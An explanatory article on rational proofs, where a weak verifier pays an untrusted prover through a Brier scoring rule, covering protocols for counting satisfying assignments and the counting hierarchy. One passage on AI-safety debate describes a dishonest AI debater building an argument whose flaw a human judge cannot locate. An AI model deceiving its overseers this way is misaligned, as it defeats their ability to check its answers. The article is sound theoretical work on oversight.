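# Incentive-based verification of answers from a single untrusted prover

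## A weak verifier, one strong prover and a payment

Incentive-based verification is a topic in theoretical computer science. A party with little computing power needs the answer to a hard problem and must get it from a stronger party it does not trust. The weak party pays for the answer under a rule that makes a truthful reply the most profitable one. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the field's central object, the rational proof, building on the theory of interactive proofs from the 1980s.

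The standard example is counting the solutions of a logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", whose variables can each be true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. This formula has three variables and therefore eight assignments, four of which satisfy it. In practice, the variables might stand for components that each fail with even odds, and the formula might describe the combinations in which a machine still runs. The probability that the machine runs is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by the total number of assignments.

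Suppose a customer needs to know exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables. Testing one assignment takes a moment, but there are 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion per second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Testing a few thousand random assignments gives an estimate of the share that satisfy the formula, not the exact number, and if satisfying assignments are rare, the sample will probably contain none. Some programs count far faster by exploiting the structure of particular formulas, but no known program is fast on all of them. Now suppose a company with enormous computing power offers to supply the number and sends a 29-digit figure. The customer can test individual assignments but has no direct way to tell whether the figure is right.

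The customer is the verifier and the company is the prover. The verifier can run only polynomial-time computations, meaning those whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The prover has much more computing power, which is unlimited in the basic theory. The two exchange messages, and the full sequence of messages is called the transcript. The verifier may also toss coins, which are public if the prover sees the results. Babai and Moran (1988) describe the public-coin version as a game between King Arthur, the verifier, and the wizard Merlin, whose intellect Arthur respects but whose word he does not trust. Public coins are useful to Arthur because Merlin must send each message before he sees the next toss.

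### Proof against any prover

The older answer to the customer's problem is to demand a proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, widened the idea of a proof from a written text to a conversation, after which the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, which the field now calls completeness and soundness. Write n for the length of the claim and let k be any positive constant. For all sufficiently long claims:

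- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/n^k.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/n^k, whatever the prover does.

Repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote pushes the chance of error below 2^−n.

Soundness covers every possible strategy, including those of a malicious prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier therefore does not need to know what the prover wants or how it works. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, the verifier need only trust its own coin tosses.

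One of their examples shows how a verifier can use coin tosses to catch a false claim. The prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no square number leaves the remainder y when divided by x. The verifier secretly tosses n coins. Depending on each toss, it sends either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, both reduced modulo x, and asks which kind it sent. If the claim is true, the multiplied numbers are never squares, so a powerful prover can tell the two kinds apart without error. If the claim is false, the two kinds look alike, so the prover can only guess and has a 2^−n chance of getting all n right.

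Under this definition, the prover must establish true claims but has no obligation when a claim is false. A verifier that rejects therefore learns only that this prover failed to convince it, not that the claim is false. To get an answer either way, the verifier needs one proof system for the claim and another for its negation.

### A prover that wants the money

Azar and Micali replace the malicious prover with a rational one, which does whatever maximises its expected reward. Given an input x, the verifier wants to know f(x), the value of some function f, here the number of satisfying assignments. The two parties exchange messages, and the verifier then computes a payment R(x, T) from the input and the transcript T. Both parties know the reward function R in advance, the verifier can compute it in polynomial time, and its value always lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, the verifier's budget.

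In the simplest case the prover sends one message, its answer y, and the verifier tosses coins afterwards to settle the payment. The requirement is then

E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every y ≠ f(x),

where E is the average over the verifier's coin tosses. On any single occasion a wrong answer may happen to earn more than the right one. On average it earns less. For counting satisfying assignments, a payment adapted from Brier's rule, a reward for accurate probability forecasts, meets the requirement, and to compute it the verifier tests a single random assignment.

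*Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) uses a slightly more general definition. The prover's message need not be the answer itself, as long as the verifier has a fixed procedure for reading the answer off it. Several messages may tie for the highest expected reward, but all of them must lead to the correct answer. In a longer exchange, a rational prover chooses each message to maximise the expected final reward given the exchange so far, assuming it will choose later messages the same way.

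In a rational proof, the verifier trusts the prover's answer without checking it, because a wrong answer would lower the prover's expected payment. Azar and Micali give the example of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula with n variables. The verifier pays the prover for the number of satisfying assignments, y, and then only has to compare y with 2^n/2. Confirming that y is correct would require solving the counting problem that the verifier could not solve itself.

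Soundness limits the chance that any prover can convince the verifier of a false claim. A rational proof has no such limit, because a prover willing to lose money can send any number and the verifier will use it. Its guarantee assumes that the prover can work out which message has the highest expected payment and that it cares only about that payment. The second assumption can easily fail. If a competitor of the customer offers the company a bribe for a wrong count, and the bribe is larger than what the company expects to lose under the payment rule, the rational reply is the wrong count.

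The payment gives the prover a motive to take part. Completeness does not provide one, because it describes only what happens if a willing prover follows the protocol. Azar and Micali point out that their results hold for any process that, given x, outputs a y that maximises the reward function, so the prover need not be a person or firm that wants money. Economic self-interest is one reason to expect such maximisation, and there may be others.

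### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they require. The two best-known classes are P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can verify in polynomial time (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012). The table lists these and the other classes that matter for rational proofs, each with an example about the same kind of formula.

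| Class | Problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Does this particular assignment satisfy the formula? |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check | Does at least one assignment satisfy the formula? |
| coNP | Questions where every "no" has such a certificate | Is the formula false under every assignment? |
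| Polynomial hierarchy | Questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" | Is there a setting of the first half of the variables under which the formula holds for every setting of the second half? |
| PP | Questions about whether at least half of all candidates pass a polynomial-time test | Do at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula? |
| #P | Questions about how many candidates pass such a test | How many assignments satisfy the formula? (This problem is #SAT.) |
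| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Is there a value of the first variable such that for every value of the second there is a value of the third, and so on to the last, that makes the formula true? |

"Hard" here means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, though many individual formulas are easy. #SAT is also hard in the sense that every problem in #P translates quickly into it, so a fast method for #SAT would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

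A verifier that has a count can answer the example questions for NP and coNP by comparing it with zero, and the one for PP by comparing it with half the number of assignments. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, which Azar and Micali use, a polynomial-time machine can decide any question in the polynomial hierarchy if it may ask for one count. A verifier that can buy correct counts can therefore answer every question in the table except the last, which no one knows how to answer this way.

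Very few of the classes in this ordering have been proved to differ from one another. The claim that P is smaller than NP is a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Babai and Moran note that nobody knew how to separate even P from PSPACE. Theorists therefore qualify many results with "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses". A collapse would mean that beyond some number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", further alternations add no computational power. Most theorists think this is unlikely.

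Payment does not enlarge the class of problems that interactive proofs can verify when the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the input. Adi Shamir completed the proof that interactive proofs with polynomially many messages cover exactly PSPACE, and Azar and Micali show that rational proofs with polynomially many rounds cover the same class. Rational proofs cover at least PSPACE because the verifier can run an ordinary interactive proof and pay one dollar if it accepts and nothing if it rejects. PSPACE includes exact counting, so a customer willing to exchange that many messages could obtain an interactive proof of the count from a single malicious prover without paying. Musatov and Potapov explain that payment makes a difference when the number of rounds and the amount of communication are limited.

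A payment makes a large difference when the exchange is limited to a constant number of rounds. Babai and Moran show that any interactive proof with a constant number of rounds can be reduced to two moves, a random string from Arthur and a reply from Merlin. If every claim in coNP had such a short proof, including the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Proving an exact count is at least as hard, because a count of zero means that the formula has no satisfying assignment. In a short exchange, Merlin can prove an approximate lower bound. For example, he can almost surely convince Arthur that a formula has at least a million satisfying assignments if it has more than 1.1 million, and he will almost surely fail if it has fewer than a million. This protects Arthur against overstated counts but not understated ones. With a payment, Merlin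 only needs to send a single message containing the exact count.

### Certificates, rivals and rewards

Musatov and Potapov describe the practical setting as cloud computing. A client sends a task to a server, gets a response and wants to know whether the server did the work. If the task is in NP, the server can attach a certificate. For example, if the server claims that a formula is satisfiable, it can send a satisfying assignment, which the client can check without trusting the server. An interactive proof extends this approach by letting the client question the server instead of reading a certificate.

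No short certificate for an exact count is known. A list of all satisfying assignments could contain 10^29 entries, and the client would still need to know that the server had left none out.

A client can also hire a second server to challenge the first one's answer. Computer scientists study this arrangement as refereed games. In AI safety it is called debate, with two AI models as the provers and a human as the judge. A false answer would probably not survive, because a rival able to find the error gains by pointing it out. With a reward, the client needs neither a certificate nor a rival. Nobody exposes errors, so the client may never learn of one and relies instead on the server having had no reason to make it.

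Using a single prover is attractive because a useful rival is hard to guarantee. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, list the assumptions behind debate: the two models have equal abilities, their training gives them the right incentives to debate, and one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be true only in some settings. For example, a dishonest debater might build a long argument whose flaw is very hard to locate. An honest opponent of equal ability would then know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

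Chen and colleagues return to a single prover for these reasons, but they do not pay it. They construct sound interactive proofs for certain computations that consult a source such as human judgement. A rational proof also uses one prover, and for exact counting it needs only one message, while an interactive proof needs many. Its weakness is that it relies on the prover having the motives the verifier assumes, and unlike debate, it has no second party who might notice if the prover's motives are different.

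## Paying for an answer with a scoring rule

The payment that makes an honest count profitable comes from weather forecasting. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain may be good even if the day stays dry, so a weather service needs some way to grade probabilities against what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, explained how a bad grading system makes forecasts worse. Forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather, so they may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", which means announcing something other than what they believe.

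Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score under which forecasters gain nothing from this. On each occasion, the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The outcome that occurs counts as 1 and the others as 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and these values, averaged over all occasions, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2, for a forecaster who is always certain of something that does not happen. In Brier's example, it rains on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart and always gives the same forecast scores 0.42 by announcing a 30 per cent chance of rain and 0.44 by announcing 20 per cent. Every constant forecast other than the true frequency scores worse than 0.42.

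### Strictly proper scoring rules

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition, treating the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximise. Take an event with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and a forecaster who believes that outcome 1 has probability p. The forecaster reports a probability q, which may differ from p, and receives S(q, 1) if outcome 1 occurs and S(q, 0) if it does not. The expected reward is

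p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule S is proper if, for every p, the report q = p maximizes the expected reward, and strictly proper if no other report does. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), theorists in the 1970s developed such rules into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and into a foundation for subjective probability theory.

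Some natural-looking rules fail the test. One pays the forecaster the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so q for outcome 1 and 1 − q for outcome 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this linear score is improper despite its intuitive appeal. With p = 5/8, the expected reward is 3/8 + q/4, which is highest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Another rule pays 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that p = 5/8 earns the same expected reward for any report above 1/2, so the rule reveals only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 1/2.

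Brier's rule, which AI researchers now also use to reward language models in training, is strictly proper. Written as a reward, it pays twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, minus 1. For two outcomes this simplifies to

S(q, 1) = −2(1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = −2q².

The expected reward for reporting q when the true probability is p is therefore

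−2p(1 − q)² − 2(1 − p)q² = −2(p − 2pq + q²) = −2p(1 − p) − 2(p − q)².

The first term of the last expression does not depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. Reporting q instead of p worsens the forecaster's average score by exactly 2(p − q)², which proves that the rule is strictly proper. Brier's rain example fits the formula, since announcing 0.2 instead of 0.3 worsened the score by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

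The subtracted squares keep the forecaster from exaggerating. If the forecaster raises its report q by a small amount ε, the outcome-dependent part of the payment rises by (4p − 2)ε on average, and the sum of squares rises by about (4q − 2)ε. Raising the report therefore increases the expected payment when q is below p, and lowering it does so when q is above p.

Many other rules are strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery show that every strictly convex function of the probability (one whose graph always curves upwards) generates such a rule. They also cite a 1971 result by Savage that distinguishes Brier's rule from the others. If a rule for two outcomes gives the same expected loss for reporting q when the truth is p as for reporting p when the truth is q, that loss must be a multiple of (p − q)².

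Brier's rule is also bounded, which helps a verifier with a fixed budget. Its values lie between −2 and 0, and *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) points out that a verifier can shift and rescale them to be non-negative without losing strict properness. Adding a constant to every payment, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the order of the expected rewards unchanged. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper but has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gave that outcome probability zero would owe an infinite sum.

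### A one-message protocol for #SAT

A count of satisfying assignments is not a forecast, because the number is fixed and nothing about it is uncertain. Azar and Micali turn it into one by dividing it by the number of assignments. If a formula φ with n variables has #φ satisfying assignments, then p = #φ/2^n is the probability that a random assignment satisfies it. A prover that reports a count y is in effect forecasting this event with probability q = y/2^n. The protocol has three steps:

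1. The prover sends an integer y between 0 and 2^n.
2. The verifier tosses n coins to choose a value for each variable and checks whether the resulting assignment satisfies φ. It sets b = 1 if it does and b = 0 if not.
3. The verifier computes q = y/2^n and α = q² + (1 − q)². It pays the prover 2q − α + 1 if b = 1, and 2(1 − q) − α + 1 if b = 0.

The verifier then takes y as its answer. The payment is Brier's rule plus 2, so it lies between 0 and 2, and the expected loss for a wrong count is still 2(p − q)².

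For example, the formula "(a or b) and (a or c)" is true in all four assignments where a is true, and in the one where a is false and both b and c are true. So 5 of its 8 assignments satisfy it, and p = 0.625. The table gives the payments for five possible reports.

| Reported count | Payment if the tested assignment satisfies the formula (5 chances in 8) | Payment if it does not (3 chances in 8) | Expected payment | Expected loss |
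|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.78125 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.03125 |
| 5 | 1.71875 | 1.21875 | 1.53125 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.03125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.28125 |

Reporting the correct count earns the highest expected payment, but not the highest payment every time. A prover that reports 8 earns about 0.28 more than an honest one five times out of eight, and about 1.22 less the other three times. The average loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose the prover little. A report that is off by one loses 2/4^n on average, which is tiny for a formula with 100 variables.

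The guarantee assumes that a rational prover cares only about its expected payment, and the row for 4 shows why this assumption is needed. Reporting 4 earns 1.5 for certain, while the honest report earns slightly more on average, but its payment varies with the coin tosses. A risk-averse prover might prefer the certain payment and send the wrong count.

Azar and Micali's paper gives the protocol's payment in two forms. The numbered steps are correct, but a displayed formula further down omits the factor of 2 before the reported probability. Under that formula, the most profitable report would lie halfway between the true share and one half. In the example, this point is 4.5 out of 8, and reports of 4 and 5 would earn the same.

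### Sampling without computing

The protocol works because drawing a sample from a probability distribution can be far easier than computing the probability. For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier would have to test 2^100 assignments to find p by brute force, but it can test a single random assignment to get a result that is 1 with probability exactly p. The verifier needs only this result and the prover's report to apply a strictly proper scoring rule.

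In a talk, Azar and Micali describe this approach as combining two views of information. In complexity theory, information is the output of a hard-to-compute function, and a proof guarantees that it is correct. In economics, information is an expert's knowledge of how likely various states of the world are, and incentives guarantee that the expert reports it truthfully. The verifier can work out the prover's payment immediately by tossing coins, whereas a weather service has to see what the weather does before it can pay a forecaster.

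The verifier learns almost nothing from the single test about whether y is right. Unless the prover has reported 0 or 2^n, both results are compatible with its report. The verifier uses the test only to set the payment, and the prover must choose its report before it knows the coin tosses. Otherwise it could check the chosen assignment itself, report 2^n if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and collect the full payment of 2 every time. The coins must also be fair, because the best reply is always the true probability of the event that the verifier samples. If the coins favoured "true", the prover would do best to report a count distorted to match.

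It also helps that the sampled event has only two outcomes, because Brier's rule requires the verifier to add up the squares of all the reported probabilities. With exponentially many outcomes, that sum could take too long to compute. Azar and Micali prove that all known bounded proper rules that look up the probabilities of individual outcomes must look up more than a quarter of them. They also construct a bounded, strictly proper rule that looks up cumulative probabilities instead, such as the chance that the outcome is at most k. The number of look-ups it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes.

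In this protocol, the verifier's running time is proportional to the length of the formula, and the prover does no work beyond finding the count. Azar and Micali add that the protocol is, informally, a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that the verifier learns nothing except the answer. The prover sends only the count, so the verifier does not learn how the prover found it.

### How the protocol meets the definition

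Azar and Micali define one-round rational proofs for any function whose values are at most polynomially longer than its inputs. The verifier must compute the reward in polynomial time, and only the correct answer may maximize the expected reward. The protocol for #SAT meets the first condition because the verifier evaluates the formula once and does a little arithmetic. It meets the second because the expected reward for the correct count exceeds that for a report y by 2(#φ/2^n − y/2^n)², which is positive whenever y is wrong.

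For yes-or-no questions, the procedure that extracts the answer from the prover's message need only be correct for the message with the highest expected reward. Azar and Micali call the class of functions with one-round rational proofs FRMA[1] and the class of yes-or-no questions with such proofs DRMA[1], where RMA stands for "rational Merlin–Arthur".

### Payments without randomness

If the verifier tosses no coins, each reply earns a fixed payment that the verifier can compute itself, so the prover's task is to find the reply that earns the most. Azar and Micali observe that these tasks are exactly the NP optimisation problems, in which each instance has a set of feasible solutions, a polynomial-time algorithm scores each solution, and the task is to find the best one. For instance, a customer might want an assignment that meets as many conditions as possible in a formula that cannot be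 fully satisfied. The customer can pay the prover one dollar for every condition met, and a rational prover will send the best assignment it can find.

Payments of this kind almost certainly cannot elicit exact counts. Suppose that some deterministic reward made the correct count the best reply. Deciding whether any reply pays at least k would then be in NP, because the reply itself is a certificate. A polynomial-time machine with access to a solver for NP problems could use binary search to find the highest payment, and a similar search to find the reply that earns it. The machine could therefore count satisfying assignments, which by Toda's theorem would let it decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse.

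Coin tosses remove this restriction. In the protocol for #SAT, the verifier can easily compute the payment for any reply once it has tossed the coins, but it cannot compute the average payment, which depends on p, the quantity it is trying to learn. The prover can compute this average and has a strong incentive to do so, so its reply gives the verifier information that it could not have obtained by evaluating its own reward function.

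Randomness seems to matter much less in classical proofs that consist of a single message. The class MA contains the questions where such a message can convince a verifier that may toss coins. Under a widely believed assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones, MA equals NP, so letting the verifier toss coins adds no new questions to the class.

### What one message can buy

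The protocol for #SAT extends to every problem in #P. The verifier picks a random candidate, runs the problem's polynomial-time test on it and pays by Brier's rule as before. For example, to learn how many ways a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, the verifier colours the map at random and checks the borders. Azar and Micali's proof instead translates the problem into #SAT. The verifier converts the input into a formula and the prover's answer into a count for that formula. Different answers always become different counts, so a wrong answer becomes a wrong count and earns less on average.

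For questions in PP, the verifier needs only a single bit from the prover, not the full count. The prover says whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula, and the verifier tests one random assignment and pays 1 if the result agrees with the prover's claim. If 5 out of 8 assignments satisfy the formula, "yes" earns 0.625 on average and "no" earns 0.375. The payment need not be strictly proper, because the verifier only needs to know whether the share is above or below one half. An exact tie would leave the prover indifferent, but a standard adjustment shifts the share slightly so that ties never occur.

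Musatov and Potapov prove that PP is exactly the class of questions that a verifier can settle with one paid message whose length is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Whether longer messages can settle more yes-or-no questions is open, but there is reason to think they can. One candidate is whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd. A verifier can pay for the full count, which takes about n bits, and look at its last digit. Musatov and Potapov show that any one-message protocol for such questions that uses the problem only as a source of random samples, as the Brier protocol does, needs a number of bits at least proportional to n.

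Longer messages may also be necessary for the polynomial hierarchy, since nobody knows whether PP contains it. Toda's theorem still gives the hierarchy a rational proof with only one message from the prover, because a single count is enough to decide any question in it. The verifier computes a formula, pays the prover for the number of satisfying assignments, and uses that number to finish the computation.

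Musatov and Potapov give a second method, in which the verifier's computation can use many counts, even if later requests depend on earlier answers. The prover sends all the answers together. It might lie about an early count to steer the computation towards later counts with higher payments. To prevent this, the verifier scales down the payments for later counts so far that no gain on them could make up for the loss on the first lie.

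Under standard assumptions, classical one-message proofs cannot establish every true claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment, whereas a rational prover just sends the number 0. DRMA[1] contains MA because MA lies within PP, and Azar and Micali conclude that it is strictly larger than MA unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

There is also an upper limit on what a single paid message can achieve. Finding the average payment for a given reply is a counting problem, because if the verifier writes each payment in binary, the average value of a digit is the share of coin-toss sequences that make that digit 1. Someone who could get exact counts on request could therefore compute the average payment for any reply, and would only need to search for the best reply, as in an NP optimisation problem. No payment rule can let one message answer harder questions than such a search combined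 with exact counting could. Azar and Micali used the motto "There are things money can't buy" in their talk to present this as a computational limit on contracts.

### The objection that nothing has been verified

One might object that a verifier who accepts whatever number it receives has not verified anything. Azar and Micali agree with this description, and the definition of a rational proof in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) also notes that the verifier always agrees with the provers. Unlike an interactive proof, which can end in rejection, a rational proof always ends with an answer.

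The payment does not show afterwards whether the answer was correct either. In the three-variable example, an honest prover receives only 1.21875 three times out of eight, less than the 1.5 that a prover reporting 4 always receives. A verifier with many questions could compare the reported probabilities with its test results, much as Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. This would expose a prover whose reports were far off, but not one that changed the last few digits of a 29-digit count.

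The verifier deduces that the answer is correct by assuming that the prover can find the best-paid reply and is willing to send it. The exchange provides no evidence for either assumption. A transcript of the #SAT protocol would not persuade a third party who doubted the prover's motives, whereas a transcript of a classical one-message NP proof would persuade anyone able to check the certificate. The objection is right on this point, and calling the protocol a "proof" overstates what it provides.

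The premise about ability is also hard to test. Azar and Micali cite Sandroni's result that an ignorant forecaster can, with some probability, pass any test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes. Their theory avoids the problem by assuming that the prover has unlimited computing power and so always knows the count. They leave open whether a verifier could tell such a prover from one with limited computing power.

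## Asking the same prover several questions

A verifier often needs more than one answer, and its second question may depend on the prover's reply to the first. This gives the prover a new reason to lie, because misreporting the first answer can lead to a second question that pays better.

Some questions do pay better than others. When the verifier pays for counts by Brier's rule, with payments between 0 and 2, an honest prover earns on average

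1.5 + 2(p − ½)²,

where p is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. The average is lowest, at 1.5, when exactly half of them do, because the verifier's single test is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. It rises to 2 when all assignments satisfy the formula or none do, because the prover then knows how the test will turn out.

Suppose the verifier first asks how many of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (a or c)". The correct answer is 5. If the prover reports 6 or more, the verifier will next ask about a formula that every assignment satisfies. Otherwise it will ask about one that half of all assignments satisfy. The prover knows how many assignments satisfy each formula, but the verifier does not.

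| First report | Average payment for the first answer | Average payment for an honest second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 1.53125 | 1.5 | 3.03125 |
| 6 (wrong) | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The lie costs the prover 0.03125 on the first question and earns it an extra 0.5 on the second.

If the verifier fixes all its questions in advance, it can add up the payments, because each answer affects only its own payment. If later questions depend on earlier answers, using a different scoring rule does not help. Under every strictly proper rule for two outcomes, an honest prover's average payment is a strictly convex function of p, so it varies with p. The verifier cannot correct for this variation without knowing p.

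### Discounted payments

Azar and Micali solve the problem by making each payment tiny compared with the one before. First scale the payments so that they lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the smallest average loss that a wrong answer can cause in its own payment, whichever question the verifier asks. The verifier multiplies the i-th payment by γ^(i−1), where

γ = Δ/(1 + Δ).

To see why this works, suppose that the verifier asks k questions and the prover's first lie is its answer to question j. The lie costs the prover at least γ^(j−1)Δ on that question. Each later payment is at most 1 before weighting, so the most the prover can gain from all of them together is

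γ^j + γ^(j+1) + … + γ^(k−1) < γ^(j−1) · γ/(1 − γ) = γ^(j−1)Δ.

The inequality holds because the infinite series γ + γ² + γ³ + … adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and the last step holds because 1 − γ = 1/(1 + Δ). The prover therefore always loses more from the first lie than it can gain from it, whatever questions the lie leads to and however the prover answers them.

Scaling Brier's payments to between 0 and 1 halves them, so reporting a share q instead of p now costs the prover (p − q)². For a formula with 3 variables, the smallest possible lie misstates the share by 1/8, which gives Δ = 1/64 and γ = 1/65. If the second formula in the example also has 3 variables, an honest prover now earns 0.7656 + 0.75/65, or about 0.777. A prover that reports 6 earns 0.75 + 1/65, or about 0.765, so the lie is no longer profitable.

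The discount becomes extreme as formulas grow. With 20 variables, Δ is 2^−40 and γ is about 10^−12. To pay up to one dollar for the second answer, the verifier would have to offer up to 1.1 trillion dollars for the first. If the first payment is at most one dollar instead, all the others together come to less than a trillionth of a dollar. The verifier can easily afford this, but these protocols only work if the prover is sensitive to exponentially small losses, as Azar (2014) acknowledges in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*.

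Azar and Micali took the idea from prediction markets, where Chen and co-workers had used discounted scoring rules to argue that traders would be approximately truthful. The prover is exactly truthful when it reports counts. A trader can change a probability by an arbitrarily small amount, and under Brier's rule the expected loss shrinks with the square of the change, so a small enough lie may gain more than it loses. A count is a whole number, so even the smallest lie reduces the expected payment by a definite amount, and the verifier can set the discount so that later gains can't exceed that loss.

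The method also works with reward functions other than Brier's, provided the verifier knows a positive lower bound on how much a lie reduces the prover's average payment. Musatov and Potapov show how to find one. If the verifier writes the payment with t binary digits after the point and tosses m coins in all, every average payment is a multiple of 2^−(t+m). Two different averages therefore differ by at least 2^−(t+m), which the verifier can use in place of Δ.

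### Questions inside questions

Discounting lets a verifier use one prover for problems that contain counting problems. For example, a customer might have a formula that describes a machine, where some variables stand for design choices and the others for components that may fail. The customer asks whether at least half of the designs run under at least half of the failure patterns. The customer can easily pick a random design, but deciding whether it runs under enough failure patterns is itself a counting problem, which the customer cannot solve alone.

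Klaus Wagner introduced the counting hierarchy in 1986 to classify questions of this kind. Its levels are:

- Level 0 is P.
- Level 1 is PP.
- Level k + 1 asks whether at least half of all candidates pass a polynomial-time test that may itself ask questions from level k.

The customer's question about designs is at level 2. By Toda's theorem, this level already contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. All the levels lie within PSPACE.

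A small example is the formula "(a or b) and (a or c)", where a and b are the design choices and c is the component that may fail. A setting of a and b passes if at least half of the values of c make the formula true. If a is true, both values of c make it true. If a is false and b is true, one of the two values makes it true, which is enough. If a and b are both false, neither value makes it true. So 3 of the 4 settings pass.

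In the lecture notes by Shankar (2023), in *Topics in Advanced Cryptography*, the verifier asks about the outer count first. Applied to the example, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover reports how many settings of a and b pass. The correct answer is 3.
2. The verifier picks one setting of a and b at random and asks how many values of c make the formula true for it.
3. The prover answers. The verifier tests a random value of c and uses Brier's rule to calculate the payment for this inner answer.
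4. The verifier uses the inner answer to decide whether the chosen setting passes. It then calculates the payment for the outer count by Brier's rule, with "pass" or "fail" as the outcome.

The prover is now tempted instead to adjust its last answer to fit its first forecast, because the last answer determines how well that forecast scores. It has said that three quarters of the settings pass, so it wants the chosen one to pass. Suppose the verifier picks the setting where a and b are both false. The honest inner answer is 0, so the setting fails and the outer payment is 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375. If the prover says 1 instead, the setting counts as a pass and the outer payment is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. The lie raises the outer payment by 0.5 and lowers the inner one by only 0.25.

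The verifier must therefore give the inner answer the larger weight, although it comes later. The smallest loss from a lie in this example is 1/16, for an outer count that is off by one, so γ = 1/17. When the verifier multiplies the outer payment by 1/17, the prover gains only about 0.03 by lying about the inner answer and still loses 0.25. The prover also has no reason to lie about the outer count, because the verifier picks the setting at random and asks the same inner question regardless of the outer count.

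In both weightings, the payment for an answer must outweigh every other payment the answer can influence. In a chain of questions, early answers influence later payments, so they need the most weight. In a nested question, the inner answers determine how the outer ones are scored, so the innermost answer needs the most weight.

Azar and Micali's sketch of the nested protocol asks the questions in the wrong order for a single prover. Their verifier picks the random setting, asks the inner questions and then asks for the outer count. They first describe this with a separate prover for each level, and it works if the prover asked for the outer count has not seen the setting. A single prover learns the setting from the inner questions and can work out whether it passes. It would then report that all settings pass or that none do, depending on the result, and collect the full payment. The verifier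 can prevent this by asking for the outer count first.

Musatov and Potapov's independent proof uses this corrected order and needs only one bit for the outer answer. The prover first sends that bit, yes or no. The verifier then sends a random candidate, and they run a protocol for the inner question about that candidate. The verifier pays half of the inner reward, plus Δ/4 if the prover's first bit agrees with the inner result. Lying in the inner protocol costs the prover at least Δ/2 and gains it at most Δ/4, so it does best to answer the inner question truthfully. Its best first bit is then the answer that more than half of the candidates would support.

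### The counting hierarchy theorem

Each further level of nesting adds one round to the protocol, so a question at level k of the counting hierarchy has a rational proof with k rounds. Azar and Micali prove the converse, that every question with a constant-round rational proof (one whose number of rounds does not grow with the size of the input) lies somewhere in the counting hierarchy. The counting hierarchy is therefore exactly the set of questions a verifier can answer by paying one prover over a fixed number of rounds.

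The proof of the converse uses backward induction to determine what a rational prover would say, starting with its last message. If all the earlier messages are known, the average payment for a candidate last message depends only on the verifier's remaining coin tosses, and computing it is a counting problem. Finding the message with the highest average is a search over candidates. Counting and searching together take two levels of the hierarchy.

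One round earlier, the value of a message is the prover's average reward over the verifier's next coin tosses, assuming the prover then continues optimally. The previous step showed how to compute that continuation, so this step again needs one count and one search, which add two levels. After k rounds, the calculation has used 2k levels. One more level covers combining the messages and reading off the answer. A k-round rational proof therefore cannot settle anything beyond level 2k + 1.

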